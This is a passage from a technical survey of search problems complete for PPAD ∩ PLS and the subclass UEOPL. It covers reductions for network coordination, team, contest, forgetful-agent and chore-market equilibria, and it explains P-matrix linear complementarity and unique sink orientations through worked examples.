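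In the new version, each of N players has two roads through a grid with 2N rows and columns, one for each action in the coordination game. Player i's roads are numbered 2i − 1 and 2i. Road r starts at the left of row r, runs right to the diagonal and then down column r to the bottom. If r is larger than c, roads r and c cross in row r, column c. For example, player 1's second road is road 2 and player 3's first road is road 5, so they cross in row 5, column 2.

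At a crossing between two players' roads, the roads share an edge with cost wk. Here k is the number of users, and w is 1 minus the payoff for that pair of actions, or 0 if the two players do not interact. A player who uses the edge alone has a cost of w, but a fixed cost at the start of each road evens out these costs. If both players use the edge, each has an additional cost of w. A player's total cost is therefore a constant minus their payoff in the coordination game.

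Players must not be able to gain by leaving one road and continuing on another. Horizontal edges in row r cost rD, where D is larger than all the crossing costs a player could incur, so traveling right in a lower row than necessary adds a large cost. Extra costs at the entrances and exits make each player's two roads cost the same apart from the crossings. The only shortcut that could still help a player would be to switch between their own two roads where they cross, so a bridge there keeps the roads apart. Every other route is worse than one of the two roads, whatever the other players do. No equilibrium uses such a route, even with a small probability, so the construction also works for mixed equilibria.

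So far, some edges have fixed costs, whereas the theorem requires costs proportional to the number of users. Only one player can use each entrance or exit, so a fixed cost z there can become zk. For each horizontal edge, the reduction adds K = 16N³ dummy players who have no other route and sets the cost to

zk/(K + 1).

A single real player on the edge then has a cost of exactly z. No two real players share a horizontal edge on the intended roads, and on other routes the extra cost of sharing one is too small to matter.

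Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan used OpenAI's model GPT-6.0 Astra to adapt the grid, and were surprised that apparently nobody had noticed this reduction before. The reduction covers games where players have different starts and destinations, not the easy case where all players share both.

### Perfect and proper equilibria

Some equilibria are implausible because they depend on nobody ever making a mistake. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose A by mistake, A is the better choice.

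Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibria exclude such cases. In an ε-perfect equilibrium, every player chooses every action with positive probability, but chooses an action that is not a best reply with probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-perfect equilibria as ε goes to 0. In the example, only the equilibrium where both players choose A is perfect. Roger Myerson's proper equilibria add a requirement: if one mistake lowers a player's payoff more than another, the player makes it much less often. When each player has only two actions, there is at most one possible mistake, so the two definitions are equivalent.

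Every perfect or proper equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so finding either kind in a network coordination game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues had already proved that both problems lie in PPAD ∩ PLS for pairwise games with a potential function, so the new theorem makes them complete for that class in network coordination games. To find a perfect equilibrium, one can run gradient descent on the potential while keeping every probability above some tiny ε. An ε with polynomially many bits is small enough that an exact perfect equilibrium can be recovered from the result.

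The restriction can also lead to better outcomes. In a game with two players and two actions each, ordinary gradient descent often stopped at equilibria with low payoffs, but descent with ε = 0.01 approached the only perfect equilibrium, which was also the best outcome. The membership proof does not extend beyond pairwise interactions. In three-player games with shared payoffs, even checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard.

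## Which other problems are complete for the class?

Researchers have since proved completeness for games between symmetric players, games between a team and an adversary, decisions by a forgetful agent, and markets for chores. In each case, the solutions correspond to the KKT points of some function, and this correspondence usually puts the problem in both PPAD and PLS. The function is rarely part of the problem's definition, so researchers had to find it first.

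| Problem | Function whose KKT points give the solutions | Starting point of the hardness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium of a game with a shared payoff | The payoff when both players use the same strategy | Quadratic-KKT |
| Mixed equilibrium of simultaneous contests | The expected potential | Games with shared five-player payoffs |
| Equilibrium between a team and one adversary | The team's worst-case loss | Games with shared payoffs |
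| Equilibrium of an agent who forgets | The agent's expected payoff | KKT points of polynomials |
| Competitive equilibrium for chores | A sum of logarithms of the pay for the chores | Quadratic-KKT |

### Players who share a payoff

If two players always receive the same payoff, finding an equilibrium is trivial, because the highest entry in the payoff table is an equilibrium. The task becomes harder if both players must use the same strategy. Suppose each chooses left or right, and both receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The game has two pure equilibria, but in each, one player goes left and the other goes right, and nothing in the game determines which player goes left. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin to choose.

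Let A be the matrix of shared payoffs, with aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, so swapping the players changes nothing. If both players use the probabilities x, each has expected payoff xᵀAx. The derivative of this payoff with respect to xᵢ is 2(Ax)ᵢ, twice the expected payoff of action i against x. Therefore, at a KKT point of −xᵀAx on the simplex, x uses only actions with the highest expected payoff, which is the condition for a symmetric equilibrium. In the example, if p is the probability of going left, the payoff is 2p(1 − p), and the only KKT point is p = 1/2.

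This correspondence puts the problem in PPAD ∩ PLS. To show that it is complete, *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* reduces Quadratic-KKT on the box [0,1]ⁿ to the same problem on the simplex. Each variable xᵢ is paired with a new variable yᵢ ≥ 0, and a large penalty on (xᵢ + yᵢ − 1)² keeps their sum close to 1, so xᵢ can exceed 1 only slightly. A slack variable brings the total to exactly 2n, and dividing every variable by 2n gives a point on the simplex. Since the variables now sum to 1, multiplying the linear terms by this sum makes them quadratic without changing their value, and the polynomial takes the form xᵀAx.

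Every restricted class of two-player games studied earlier had turned out to be either solvable in polynomial time or PPAD-complete. Symmetric games with shared payoffs were the first natural class whose complexity fell between the two.

The result also extends to imitation games, where the equilibrium need not be symmetric. In an imitation game, the second player receives 1 for matching the first player's action and 0 otherwise. At an equilibrium, the second player uses only actions that the first player uses, and the first player uses only best replies to the second player's strategy. Every action the second player uses is therefore a best reply to the second player's own strategy. If both players adopt that strategy, they are at a symmetric equilibrium of the game where both have the first player's payoff matrix. Finding any equilibrium of an imitation game is thus complete for PPAD ∩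 PLS if that matrix is symmetric, and PPAD-complete if the matrix can be arbitrary.

Symmetries can also exchange actions. Suppose two players each pick a colour without consulting each other. They both receive 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and 0 if they don't match. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so a strategy that respects the symmetries gives them equal probability. Randomising over these three yields 4 on average, so both players do better by choosing red. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS in games with a shared payoff. Their membership proof covers any number of players and any symmetries, while their hardness proof requires five players.

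Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete, whether or not the equilibrium must respect the game's symmetries. In two-player zero-sum games, the problem is solvable in polynomial time with or without this requirement. Having many known symmetries can also make the problem easier, because it is solvable in polynomial time if they sort all the actions into a constant number of interchangeable groups.

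### Contests with shared prizes

In *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022) study players who compete in several contests at once. For example, news websites compete for different groups of readers, and faster updates may attract readers of both financial and sports news. Everyone who reaches a contest's threshold gets an equal share of its fixed prize. Finding even a single player's best choice is NP-hard if players can combine activities freely, so Elkind and colleagues let each player put effort into only one activity, which may still count in several contests.

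When each contest splits its prize equally among its winners, a winner's share depends only on the number of winners. The game is therefore a congestion game, and Rosenthal's potential puts the problem of finding a mixed equilibrium in PPAD ∩ PLS. Equal sharing is more restrictive than the arbitrary cost functions allowed in general congestion games, but Elkind and colleagues proved that the problem is still complete for the class.

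Their reduction starts from the games with five-player payoffs that Babichenko and Rubinstein used, but the idea is easier to see with two players. Suppose both should receive u(a, b) when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b, and let M be the highest payoff. For every pair (a, b), create a contest with prize

v(a, b) = 2(M − u(a, b)),

which player 1 wins by playing a and player 2 by playing b. If they play a and b, player 1 wins one contest for every action of player 2, but has to share only the prize v(a, b). The loss from sharing is v(a, b)/2 = M − u(a, b). The other winnings still depend on a, so a further contest for each action, which only player 1 can win, tops them up to the same total. Player 2 gets similar contests. Each player then receives a constant plus u(a, b), as required. Now that games with pairwise payoffs are also known to be complete, this simple version is enough to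 prove hardness.

### A team against an adversary

In an adversarial team game, the members of a team all lose U, and a single adversary wins U. The team members cannot coordinate their random choices. If they could, they would act as one player, and linear programming would solve the game. If the adversary has only one action, the team members are playing a game with a shared payoff, so hardness for large teams follows from the theorem about congestion games. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues proved membership in PPAD ∩ PLS in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023).

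Membership in PPAD follows from Nash's theorem. For PLS, the obstacle is that U is not a potential function, as in other min-max problems. The proof instead assumes that the adversary always gives a best reply, and measures the team's worst-case loss

φ(x) = max_y U(x, y).

Suppose the team has one member, who shows heads with probability x, and the adversary wins 1 by matching the coin and loses 1 otherwise. The adversary expects 2x − 1 from heads and 1 − 2x from tails. The larger of these is φ(x) = |2x − 1|, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where heads and tails are both best replies. The team would want to lower x if the adversary always played heads, and raise it if the adversary always played tails. The two payoffs have slopes 2 and −2, which cancel when the adversary plays heads and tails with probability 1/2 each, and this gives the equilibrium.

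The same works for larger teams. By linear programming duality, at any stationary point of φ some mixture of the adversary's best replies leaves no team member with a reason to move, and a linear program finds it. A remaining difficulty is that φ has creases, like the one at x = 1/2. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore smooth it by means of its Moreau envelope,

φ_λ(x) = min_x′ (φ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖²/(2λ)),

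which is differentiable if λ > 0 is small enough. An approximate value of this envelope serves as the objective of the local search.

The argument needs a single adversary, who can mix best replies in any proportions. Two adversaries who randomise independently cannot do this with their best joint replies. If those replies are "both heads" and "both tails", mixing them independently also produces one head and one tail. With one adversary, U is also linear in y, so φ(x) is easy to compute, whereas with two, computing it requires maximising a function that is generally not concave.

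Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, study games with pairwise payoffs, where two teammates share a payoff and two opponents play a zero-sum game. Finding an equilibrium is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS if the members of one team don't affect each other's payoffs, so that each has a best reply that doesn't depend on the others on that team. This holds even if every player has only two actions. The hardness proof reduces from Quadratic-KKT. It also shows that min-max problems are hard at exponential precision for bilinear polynomials that are concave in the maximising player's variables.

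A team of two is enough for completeness, although two players with a shared payoff and no adversary have an obvious equilibrium. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, use the adversary to force the two team members to play symmetrically. Suppose both members receive 2 if their choices differ and 1 if they match, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be their probabilities of choosing action i. The adversary can bet that the first member uses action i more than the second, which costs the team

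(2/ε)(xᵢ − yᵢ),

or make the opposite bet, or choose a safe action that costs the team 2.

Let ε = 0.01. If the members always make different choices, they lose 200 when the adversary bets correctly. Either member can avoid this loss by copying the other, but then receives 1 instead of 2 in the original game. At a sufficiently accurate equilibrium, their probabilities for each action therefore differ by at most 2ε. The adversary then has little reason to bet and almost always chooses the safe action when ε is small enough, so the members respond to each other nearly as they would without an adversary. Their strategies form an approximate symmetric equilibrium of the original game, and finding such an equilibrium is hard. All the payoffs are pairwise, so finding an equilibrium is already complete for the class in three-player games with pairwise payoffs.

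If the payoffs can depend on all three players at once, the only equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which cannot be written exactly as fractions. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example with two actions per player. In its only equilibrium, one team member chooses the first action with probability (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.21.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete when both teams have at least two members, so it probably lies outside PPAD ∩ PLS. The result holds even at moderate precision, whereas against a single adversary an algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε. The result also holds for two large teams with pairwise payoffs. This settles a question open since 2011, when Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved hardness for three teams.

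The proof adapts Bernasconi and Castiglioni's reduction for min-max problems on the cube. That reduction encodes a circuit in the distances between the players' variables, but these distances contain squares, which cannot occur in the expected payoff of a game. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore give each variable a copy, replace (xᵢ − yᵢ)² by (xᵢ − yᵢ)(x′ᵢ − y′ᵢ), and add small games that make each copy agree with its original. They can do this because each side now has two players, one for the original variables and one for the copies.

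### An agent who forgets

A single agent can also face an equilibrium problem if it cannot remember its earlier decisions. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver must take the second exit of a motorway to get home, but the exits look the same and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

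The driver can only choose one probability p of driving on, which applies at both exits. The expected payoff is

u(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. According to causal decision theory, an action is only as good as the effects it causes, and turning off at this exit has no effect on what the driver does at the other. The driver should therefore compare the two actions here while assuming that p applies at the other exit. The driver always reaches the first exit, and reaches the second with probability p, so the chances of being at the first or the second are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). Driving on gains (4 − 3p) − 0 at the first exit and 1 − 4 = −3 at the second. The expected gain is

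((4 − 3p) − 3p)/(1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

In a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, the agent cannot gain from such a change at a single decision point. Here the gain must be zero, so p = 2/3 again. The numerator 4 − 6p is the derivative of u, and a similar relation holds in every game of this kind. Each outcome's probability is a product of action probabilities, so the expected payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities. By the product rule, its derivative with respect to an action's probability is the sum of the effects of taking that action at each point where the agent might be, each weighted by the chance of reaching that point. Causal decision theory uses the same sum, apart from a common factor. The CDT equilibria are therefore the KKT points of −u, and finding one approximately is in PPAD ∩ PLS.

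A CDT equilibrium can be a bad plan. If the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2, then u(p) = 1 − p + 2p², and p = 0, p = 1/4 and p = 1 are all CDT equilibria, with payoffs 1, 7/8 and 2. The equilibrium p = 1/4 is the worst possible plan. Finding the best plan means maximising the polynomial, which is NP-hard in general.

To prove hardness, we can turn a polynomial into a game. A chance move selects one of its terms, and the agent then makes one decision for each variable in that term, without knowing which term it is. For a square such as x², the agent faces the same decision twice on one path, as the driver does. Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues proved completeness results for such games in 2023 and 2024. In later work on symmetries, they point out that there seems to be no sharp distinction between an absent-minded agent, several copies of one agent, and symmetric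 players who all use the same strategy.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding KKT points of bilinear polynomials is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. They note that, because these polynomials contain no squares, finding an exact CDT equilibrium is complete even for agents who never face the same decision twice. The problem remains complete when the game is only a chance move followed by at most two decisions with two actions each.

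For example, let the agent answer "yes" to question X with probability x and to question Y with probability y. The agent faces only X, only Y, or both, each with probability 1/3. It earns 3/2 for answering "yes" when it faces one question, and loses 3 if it faces both and answers "yes" to both. The expected payoff is (x + y)/2 − xy, the negative of the two-player polynomial in the proof for coordination games. Its CDT equilibria are the KKT points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). The agent must still be forgetful, because when it reaches Y it must not remember whether it has already answered X.

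### Markets for chores

Economists use competitive equilibria to divide goods fairly. Each agent gets a budget, and at the equilibrium prices, everyone buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford and nothing is left over. If everyone's preferences are linear, the equilibria are the solutions of a convex optimisation problem, and polynomial-time algorithms find them. Chores are tasks that nobody wants to do but somebody has to. When agents divide chores, each agent a has an amount B_a to earn instead of a budget. Doing one unit of chore j causes agent a a disutility of d_aj > 0 and pays p_j. At an equilibrium, all agents earn their amounts with as little disutility as possible, and together they do all the chores.

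Suppose two agents each have to earn 1, and there is one unit of each of two chores. Agent 1 has disutility 1 for chore 1 and 3 for chore 2, and for agent 2 it is the other way round. This market has three equilibria:

| Pay for chores 1 and 2 | Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 3/2 | all of chore 1 and a third of chore 2 | two thirds of chore 2 |
| 1 and 1 | all of chore 1 | all of chore 2 |
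| 3/2 and 1/2 | two thirds of chore 1 | a third of chore 1 and all of chore 2 |

In the first row, chore 2 pays agent 1 three times as much as chore 1 for three times the disutility, so agent 1 is willing to do both. By contrast, equilibrium prices are unique for goods with linear preferences.

Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and colleagues placed the problem in PPAD ∩ PLS in 2022. Later work connected the equilibria to the KKT points of a non-convex optimisation problem, which is to maximise

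Ψ(p) = −Σ_a B_a log max_j (p_j/d_aj),

where total pay must equal the total amount the agents have to earn. The ratio p_j/d_aj is what agent a earns from chore j per unit of disutility. In the example, the first and third equilibria are local maxima of Ψ, with a value of about 0.29. The second is a local minimum with value 0, but it still satisfies the first-order conditions.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*, used this function to prove the first completeness result for a market problem. They reduce from Quadratic-KKT, so they have to make a sum of logarithms behave like a given quadratic polynomial Q. For small t,

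−log(1 + tx) = −tx + t²x²/2 + an error of order t³,

which supplies a square. Their basic market has one agent and one chore for each of the n variables of Q, plus one extra of each. Each agent has disutility 1 for their own chore and for the extra chore, and 1 + t for all others. The reduction sets the pay for chore j to

(1 + txⱼ)/(1 + tx̄),

where the extra chore counts as having x₀ = 0, and x̄ is the average over all n + 1 chores. The agents' own chores then always give them the highest pay per unit of disutility, so Ψ is a sum of terms −log(1 + txⱼ) + log(1 + tx̄). The linear parts cancel, and up to small errors what remains is

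(t²/2)(Σxⱼ² − (Σxⱼ)²/(n + 1)).

This is a quadratic polynomial, but generally not the desired one. Most of the proof consists of adding agents and chores that supply the missing terms, so that Ψ becomes a constant plus αQ for some α > 0, with an error whose slope is at most αε. The equilibrium pay then gives an ε-KKT point of Q.

Finding an equilibrium of the market is hard only at high precision, because algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε. An exact equilibrium is also easy to find if the number of agents or the number of chores is fixed.

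### Proving membership in two halves

Since CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS, we can prove that a problem is in CLS by proving separately that it is in PPAD and in PLS, possibly by unrelated methods. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, 2026) does this for finding a kind of coarse correlated equilibrium.

The idea of an information-value-free equilibrium comes from a debate about pricing algorithms, which may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. Regulators might therefore forbid such algorithms to exploit valuable information about competitors. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can do better with a fixed action than by following the mediator. The equilibrium is information-value-free if every player has a fixed action that does just as well. Suppose two players receive 1 each if they make the same choice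 and 0 otherwise, and a mediator tosses a coin and tells both to go left or both to go right. Each player receives 1 by obeying but only 1/2 on average from any fixed action, so this equilibrium is not information-value-free.

The first half of the membership proof shows that the problem is in PPAD. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, so knowing one player's action gives no information about the others' actions. Every such equilibrium is therefore information-value-free, and finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD.

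The second half uses a learning rule called regret matching. A player's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned so far. In each round, players choose actions that have positive regret, with probabilities proportional to the regrets. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the players have d actions in total, the average regret for a player's best action stays between 0 and √(d/T) after T rounds. The lower bound guarantees that the play is information-value-free, and the upper bound guarantees that it approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

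About d/ε² rounds are enough for an error of ε. This takes too long when ε is exponentially small, but the process still yields a local search. Each node contains the round number t, the cumulative regrets, and a distribution over action combinations that produces these regrets. Each step plays one more round, and the objective is to increase t.

Adding a counter does not put every slow algorithm in PLS, because a solver could make up a state with the final round number, and checking it might require replaying the whole computation. Here, the distribution is enough to check that the regrets are correct and small enough for round t. Any state that passes this check in the last round is a solution, even if the algorithm never reaches it. The states also have to stay short, so Anagnostides and Zheng replace the random choices in each round with suitable fixed ones and compress the history into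 a distribution over at most d + 1 combinations with the same average regrets.

They conjecture that the problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, but so far they have proved only that it is at least as hard as linear complementarity with a P-matrix. The latter is one of the seven candidates of 2011, and whether it is complete is still open.

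## Is there a smaller class for problems with a single solution?

A linear complementarity problem with a P-matrix has exactly one solution, and a contraction map has exactly one fixed point. In *Unique End of Potential Line*, Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues (2018) defined UEOPL, a subclass of PPAD ∩ PLS for problems whose well-formed instances have one solution. Its defining problem is a version of End-of-Line with a potential.

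### A line with a rising potential

An instance of End-of-Potential-Line consists of the circuits S and P of an End-of-Line instance and a third circuit V, which assigns a whole number to each vertex. This potential should rise along every edge. The task is to

find an end of a path other than vertex 1, or an edge from v to S(v) with V(S(v)) ≤ V(v).

A potential cannot rise all the way round a cycle, so a well-formed graph contains only paths and isolated vertices.

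Ignoring V leaves an ordinary End-of-Line instance whose solutions all solve the original problem, so the problem is in PPAD. It is also in PLS, because moving from v to S(v) is a local search for higher V that can stop only at the end of a path or at an edge where V fails to rise. Both existence arguments apply to the same graph, unlike in Either-Solution.

Hubáček and Yogev's earlier variant, in which the potential is the distance from the start, is equally hard. If an edge raises V by more than 1, we can replace it with a chain of new vertices along which V rises by 1 at a time.

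### Why the problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* conjectured that End-of-Potential-Line was not complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Göös, Hollender and colleagues spent nine months trying to confirm this in the black-box setting, then proved in *Further Collapses in TFNP* (2022) that the problem is complete.

The proof starts from Either-Solution and restates the PPAD half as a pigeonhole problem. There are K + 1 pigeons and K holes, with circuits that compute each pigeon's hole and each hole's pigeon. The task is to find a pigeon without a hole or a hole without a pigeon. The translation from End-of-Line gives every vertex a pigeon, and every vertex except the known source a hole. An edge from u to v puts u's pigeon in v's hole, and an isolated vertex's pigeon goes in that vertex's own hole. A sink's pigeon therefore has no hole, and the hole of any source other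 than the known one has no pigeon.

The PLS half is a graph in which every node has at most one successor, but paths may merge and no circuit computes predecessors. The reduction replaces each node with a gadget that has K entrances for every node that might lead to it, but only K exits. We can step back from an entrance by checking whether the node assigned to it really leads to this one. Inside the gadget, many lines must continue as only K, so some must break off. The pigeonhole instance hides where this happens, because it appears to fit K + 1 lines into K, and a chain of such instances appears to fit any number into K. A line that breaks off inside the chain reveals a pigeon without a hole, and a line that ends at an entrance reveals a local optimum.

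The unused entrances create new starting points, which would also count as solutions. To remove them, the reduction adds a mirror image of the graph with all edges reversed and joins the end of each mirrored line to the start of the original. This would also remove the known start, so the reduction makes K copies of both graphs and adds a new start. The new start and the K mirrored ends each need a successor, and the K original starts each need a predecessor. Another pigeonhole instance connects them, so any vertex left over gives a solution to the pigeonhole problem.

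Hubáček and Yogev had already shown that their variant is in CLS, so this is a second proof that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS, and it uses no landscape or interpolation. The gradient descent proof draws an End-of-Line graph on the square, which creates unwanted KKT points, and hides them with a PLS problem. In the second proof, the unwanted solutions come from the merging paths of a local search, and a PPAD problem hides them.

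### Exposing a second line

If a problem has a unique solution, its End-of-Potential-Line instance should contain only one line, from vertex 1 to that solution. Unique-End-of-Potential-Line, the defining problem of UEOPL, therefore also accepts any proof that there is a second line. Such a proof consists of two different vertices x and y, with S(x) ≠ x and S(y) ≠ y, such that

V(x) = V(y) or V(x) < V(y) < V(S(x)).

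On a single line with a rising potential, no vertex could have a potential strictly between those of x and its successor.

Here is an instance with two lines:

| v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(v) | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| P(v) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| V(v) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The lines are 1 → 6 → 3 → 8 and 4 → 7 → 2 → 5. In End-of-Potential-Line, only the ends 4, 5 and 8 are solutions. In the unique version, pairs such as 6 and 7 are also solutions, because vertex 7 has potential 3, which lies between the potentials of vertex 6 and its successor, 2 and 4. In a larger graph, such a pair could be exponentially far from any end, and finding it would not help solve End-of-Potential-Line. If the second line were missing, vertex 8 would be the only solution.

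A unique solution may still be hard to find. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) points out that the potential alone does not allow binary search, because we can compute the potential of a given vertex but cannot find a vertex with a given potential.

### Following a P-matrix to its solution

Given M and q, a linear complementarity problem asks for x, y ≥ 0 with y = Mx + q and xᵀy = 0, so for each i at least one of xᵢ and yᵢ must be 0. Consider

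y₁ = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 and y₂ = x₂ − 1.

The matrix M has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). Its principal minors are the two diagonal entries and the determinant, all equal to 1, so M is a P-matrix. The only solution is x = (0, 1), y = (1, 0).

Lemke's algorithm finds it by adding a number z to the right-hand side of both equations. If z is at least 2, x = (0, 0) satisfies all the conditions. The algorithm then changes z continuously while keeping the conditions satisfied, and stops at z = 0. The path has a corner wherever another variable reaches 0:

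| z | x | y | Next variable to rise from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | x₁ |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | x₂ |
| 1/2 | (0, 1/2) | (0, 0) | y₁ |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | none, because the problem is solved |

The path's corners are the vertices of the line. The circuits S and P compute the next and previous corners by solving linear equations. The potential comes from z, which decreases along the whole path. Each fixed value of z gives a linear complementarity problem with the same P-matrix, and such a problem has exactly one solution, so the path cannot pass through the same value of z twice.

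In two-player games, the older Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a similar path that ends at a Nash equilibrium. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, use the sign of a determinant to give the path a direction. But an efficiently computable potential that always rose along such paths would put PPAD inside PLS.

If M is not a P-matrix, there may be several lines, and the extra solutions of UEOPL then have a natural meaning. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) both satisfy the conditions for the same z, and let u = x − x′. Then Mu = y − y′. Since xᵢyᵢ = x′ᵢy′ᵢ = 0, for every i

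uᵢ(Mu)ᵢ = −xᵢy′ᵢ − x′ᵢyᵢ ≤ 0.

A P-matrix never does this to a non-zero vector, so u proves that M is not a P-matrix. Such proofs matter because recognising P-matrices is co-NP-complete, as Ma, Végh and Vladu (2026) note in *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems*. Earlier formulations of the problem accepted only a non-positive principal minor as proof. Fearnley and colleagues could not show that changing the accepted proof leaves the complexity unchanged, but the choice doesn't matter if M is guaranteed to be a P-matrix.

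Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, even with that guarantee. The path in the example already runs through all four choices of which variable in each pair is 0, and in 1978 Katta Murty constructed larger instances on which Lemke's algorithm takes exponentially many steps. Interior-point methods depend on the matrix's handicap number, the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that multiplying the positive terms of

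x₁(Mx)₁ + … + xₙ(Mx)ₙ

by 1 + 4κ makes the sum non-negative for every x. In the example, κ is 5/16. Ma and colleagues reduced the dependence on κ from linear to a square root, the first improvement in over three decades. But κ can be exponentially large, so a polynomial-time algorithm would need a dependence closer to log κ.

### Cubes, contractions and a complete problem

We can also arrange the 2ⁿ choices of zero variables as the corners of an n-dimensional cube. At each corner, solve the linear equations and direct edge i outwards if the remaining variable of pair i is negative. If we label each corner of the example by the x-variables that may be non-zero, the edges are

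∅ → {1} → {1, 2} → {2} and ∅ → {2}.

The corner {2} is a sink and gives the solution. For a P-matrix, every face of the cube has exactly one sink, because fixing some of the choices leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. An orientation with this property is called a unique sink orientation.

The computational problem is to find the sink, given a circuit that describes the orientation. The edges of a unique sink orientation can form cycles, so they do not directly give a potential. Before Fearnley and colleagues placed the problem in UEOPL, nobody had shown that it was in either PPAD or PLS. The fastest known algorithms take exponential time in general. For orientations without cycles, *An improved randomized algorithm for finding sinks of Acyclic Unique Sink Orientations* (2026) reduces the time from e^(2√n) to about e^(√(2n)).

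UEOPL also contains the problem of finding the exact fixed point of a piecewise-linear contraction, for distances such as the Euclidean one. Restricting the problem to piecewise-linear functions ensures that the fixed point is rational. Approximate fixed points would not be unique, because all sufficiently close points would count. Simple stochastic games are also in UEOPL. More generally, *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) shows that UEOPL contains total search problems that have unique solutions and can be solved by solving suitably smaller instances of the same problem.

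Fearnley and colleagues proved that One-Permutation Discrete Contraction is complete for UEOPL. Its input is a d-dimensional grid with a circuit for each dimension i that labels every point "up", "down" or "zero". The task is to find a point that every circuit labels "zero". In a well-formed instance, fixing all coordinates after the i-th leaves exactly one point where the first i labels are zero. At that point, the label for dimension i + 1 shows which way to change coordinate i + 1. Violations of these rules also count as solutions.

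In two dimensions, we can find the solution by walking up the first column until the vertical label is zero. If the horizontal label is also zero there, we have the solution. Otherwise it points right, so we start again at the bottom of the next column. The potential (k + 1)p₂ + p₁ rises with every step, where p₁ is the height, p₂ the column and k the largest coordinate. To make the walk reversible, the reduction also stores a few earlier points.

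*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardness reduction as nested binary searches. The outermost coordinate represents a guess for the vertex halfway along the line. Take the line 1 → 6 → 3 → 8 on its own, with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its halfway vertex should have potential 2, so we can check any guess. A guess of 5 is wrong, so the inner coordinates solve the first half and find vertex 6. The successor of 6 is 3, which is less than 5, so the label for the guess 5 is "down". Once the guess is 3, the inner coordinates solve the second half and find vertex 8. Another coordinate splits each half in turn.

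### Is UEOPL strictly smaller?

Fearnley and colleagues conjectured that UEOPL (Unique End of Potential Line) is strictly smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS, because any instance with several lines has many extra solutions. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, but results in the black-box setting now give strong evidence for the conjecture.

*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where all algorithms, including the one that generates the instances, can query the same random function. It proves that PPAD ∩ PLS contains problems that are hard on average in this setting, since any algorithm that makes polynomially many queries almost always fails on them. Problems in UEOPL, by contrast, can be solved with probability at least 2/3 using polynomially many queries, though the computation between queries may take a very long time.

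The algorithm for UEOPL arranges the vertices in rows by potential and tries to jump down the line. A jump of 2ʳ rows consists of two jumps half as long, so the number of queries would normally double each time r increases by one. But Fleming and colleagues show that either a few queries are always enough to find a vertex of a line in the target row, even if the two half-jumps would need many, or the algorithm has a reasonable chance of finding two such vertices. Two vertices in the same row prove that there is a second line, which counts as a solution in UEOPL but not in End-of-Potential-Line.

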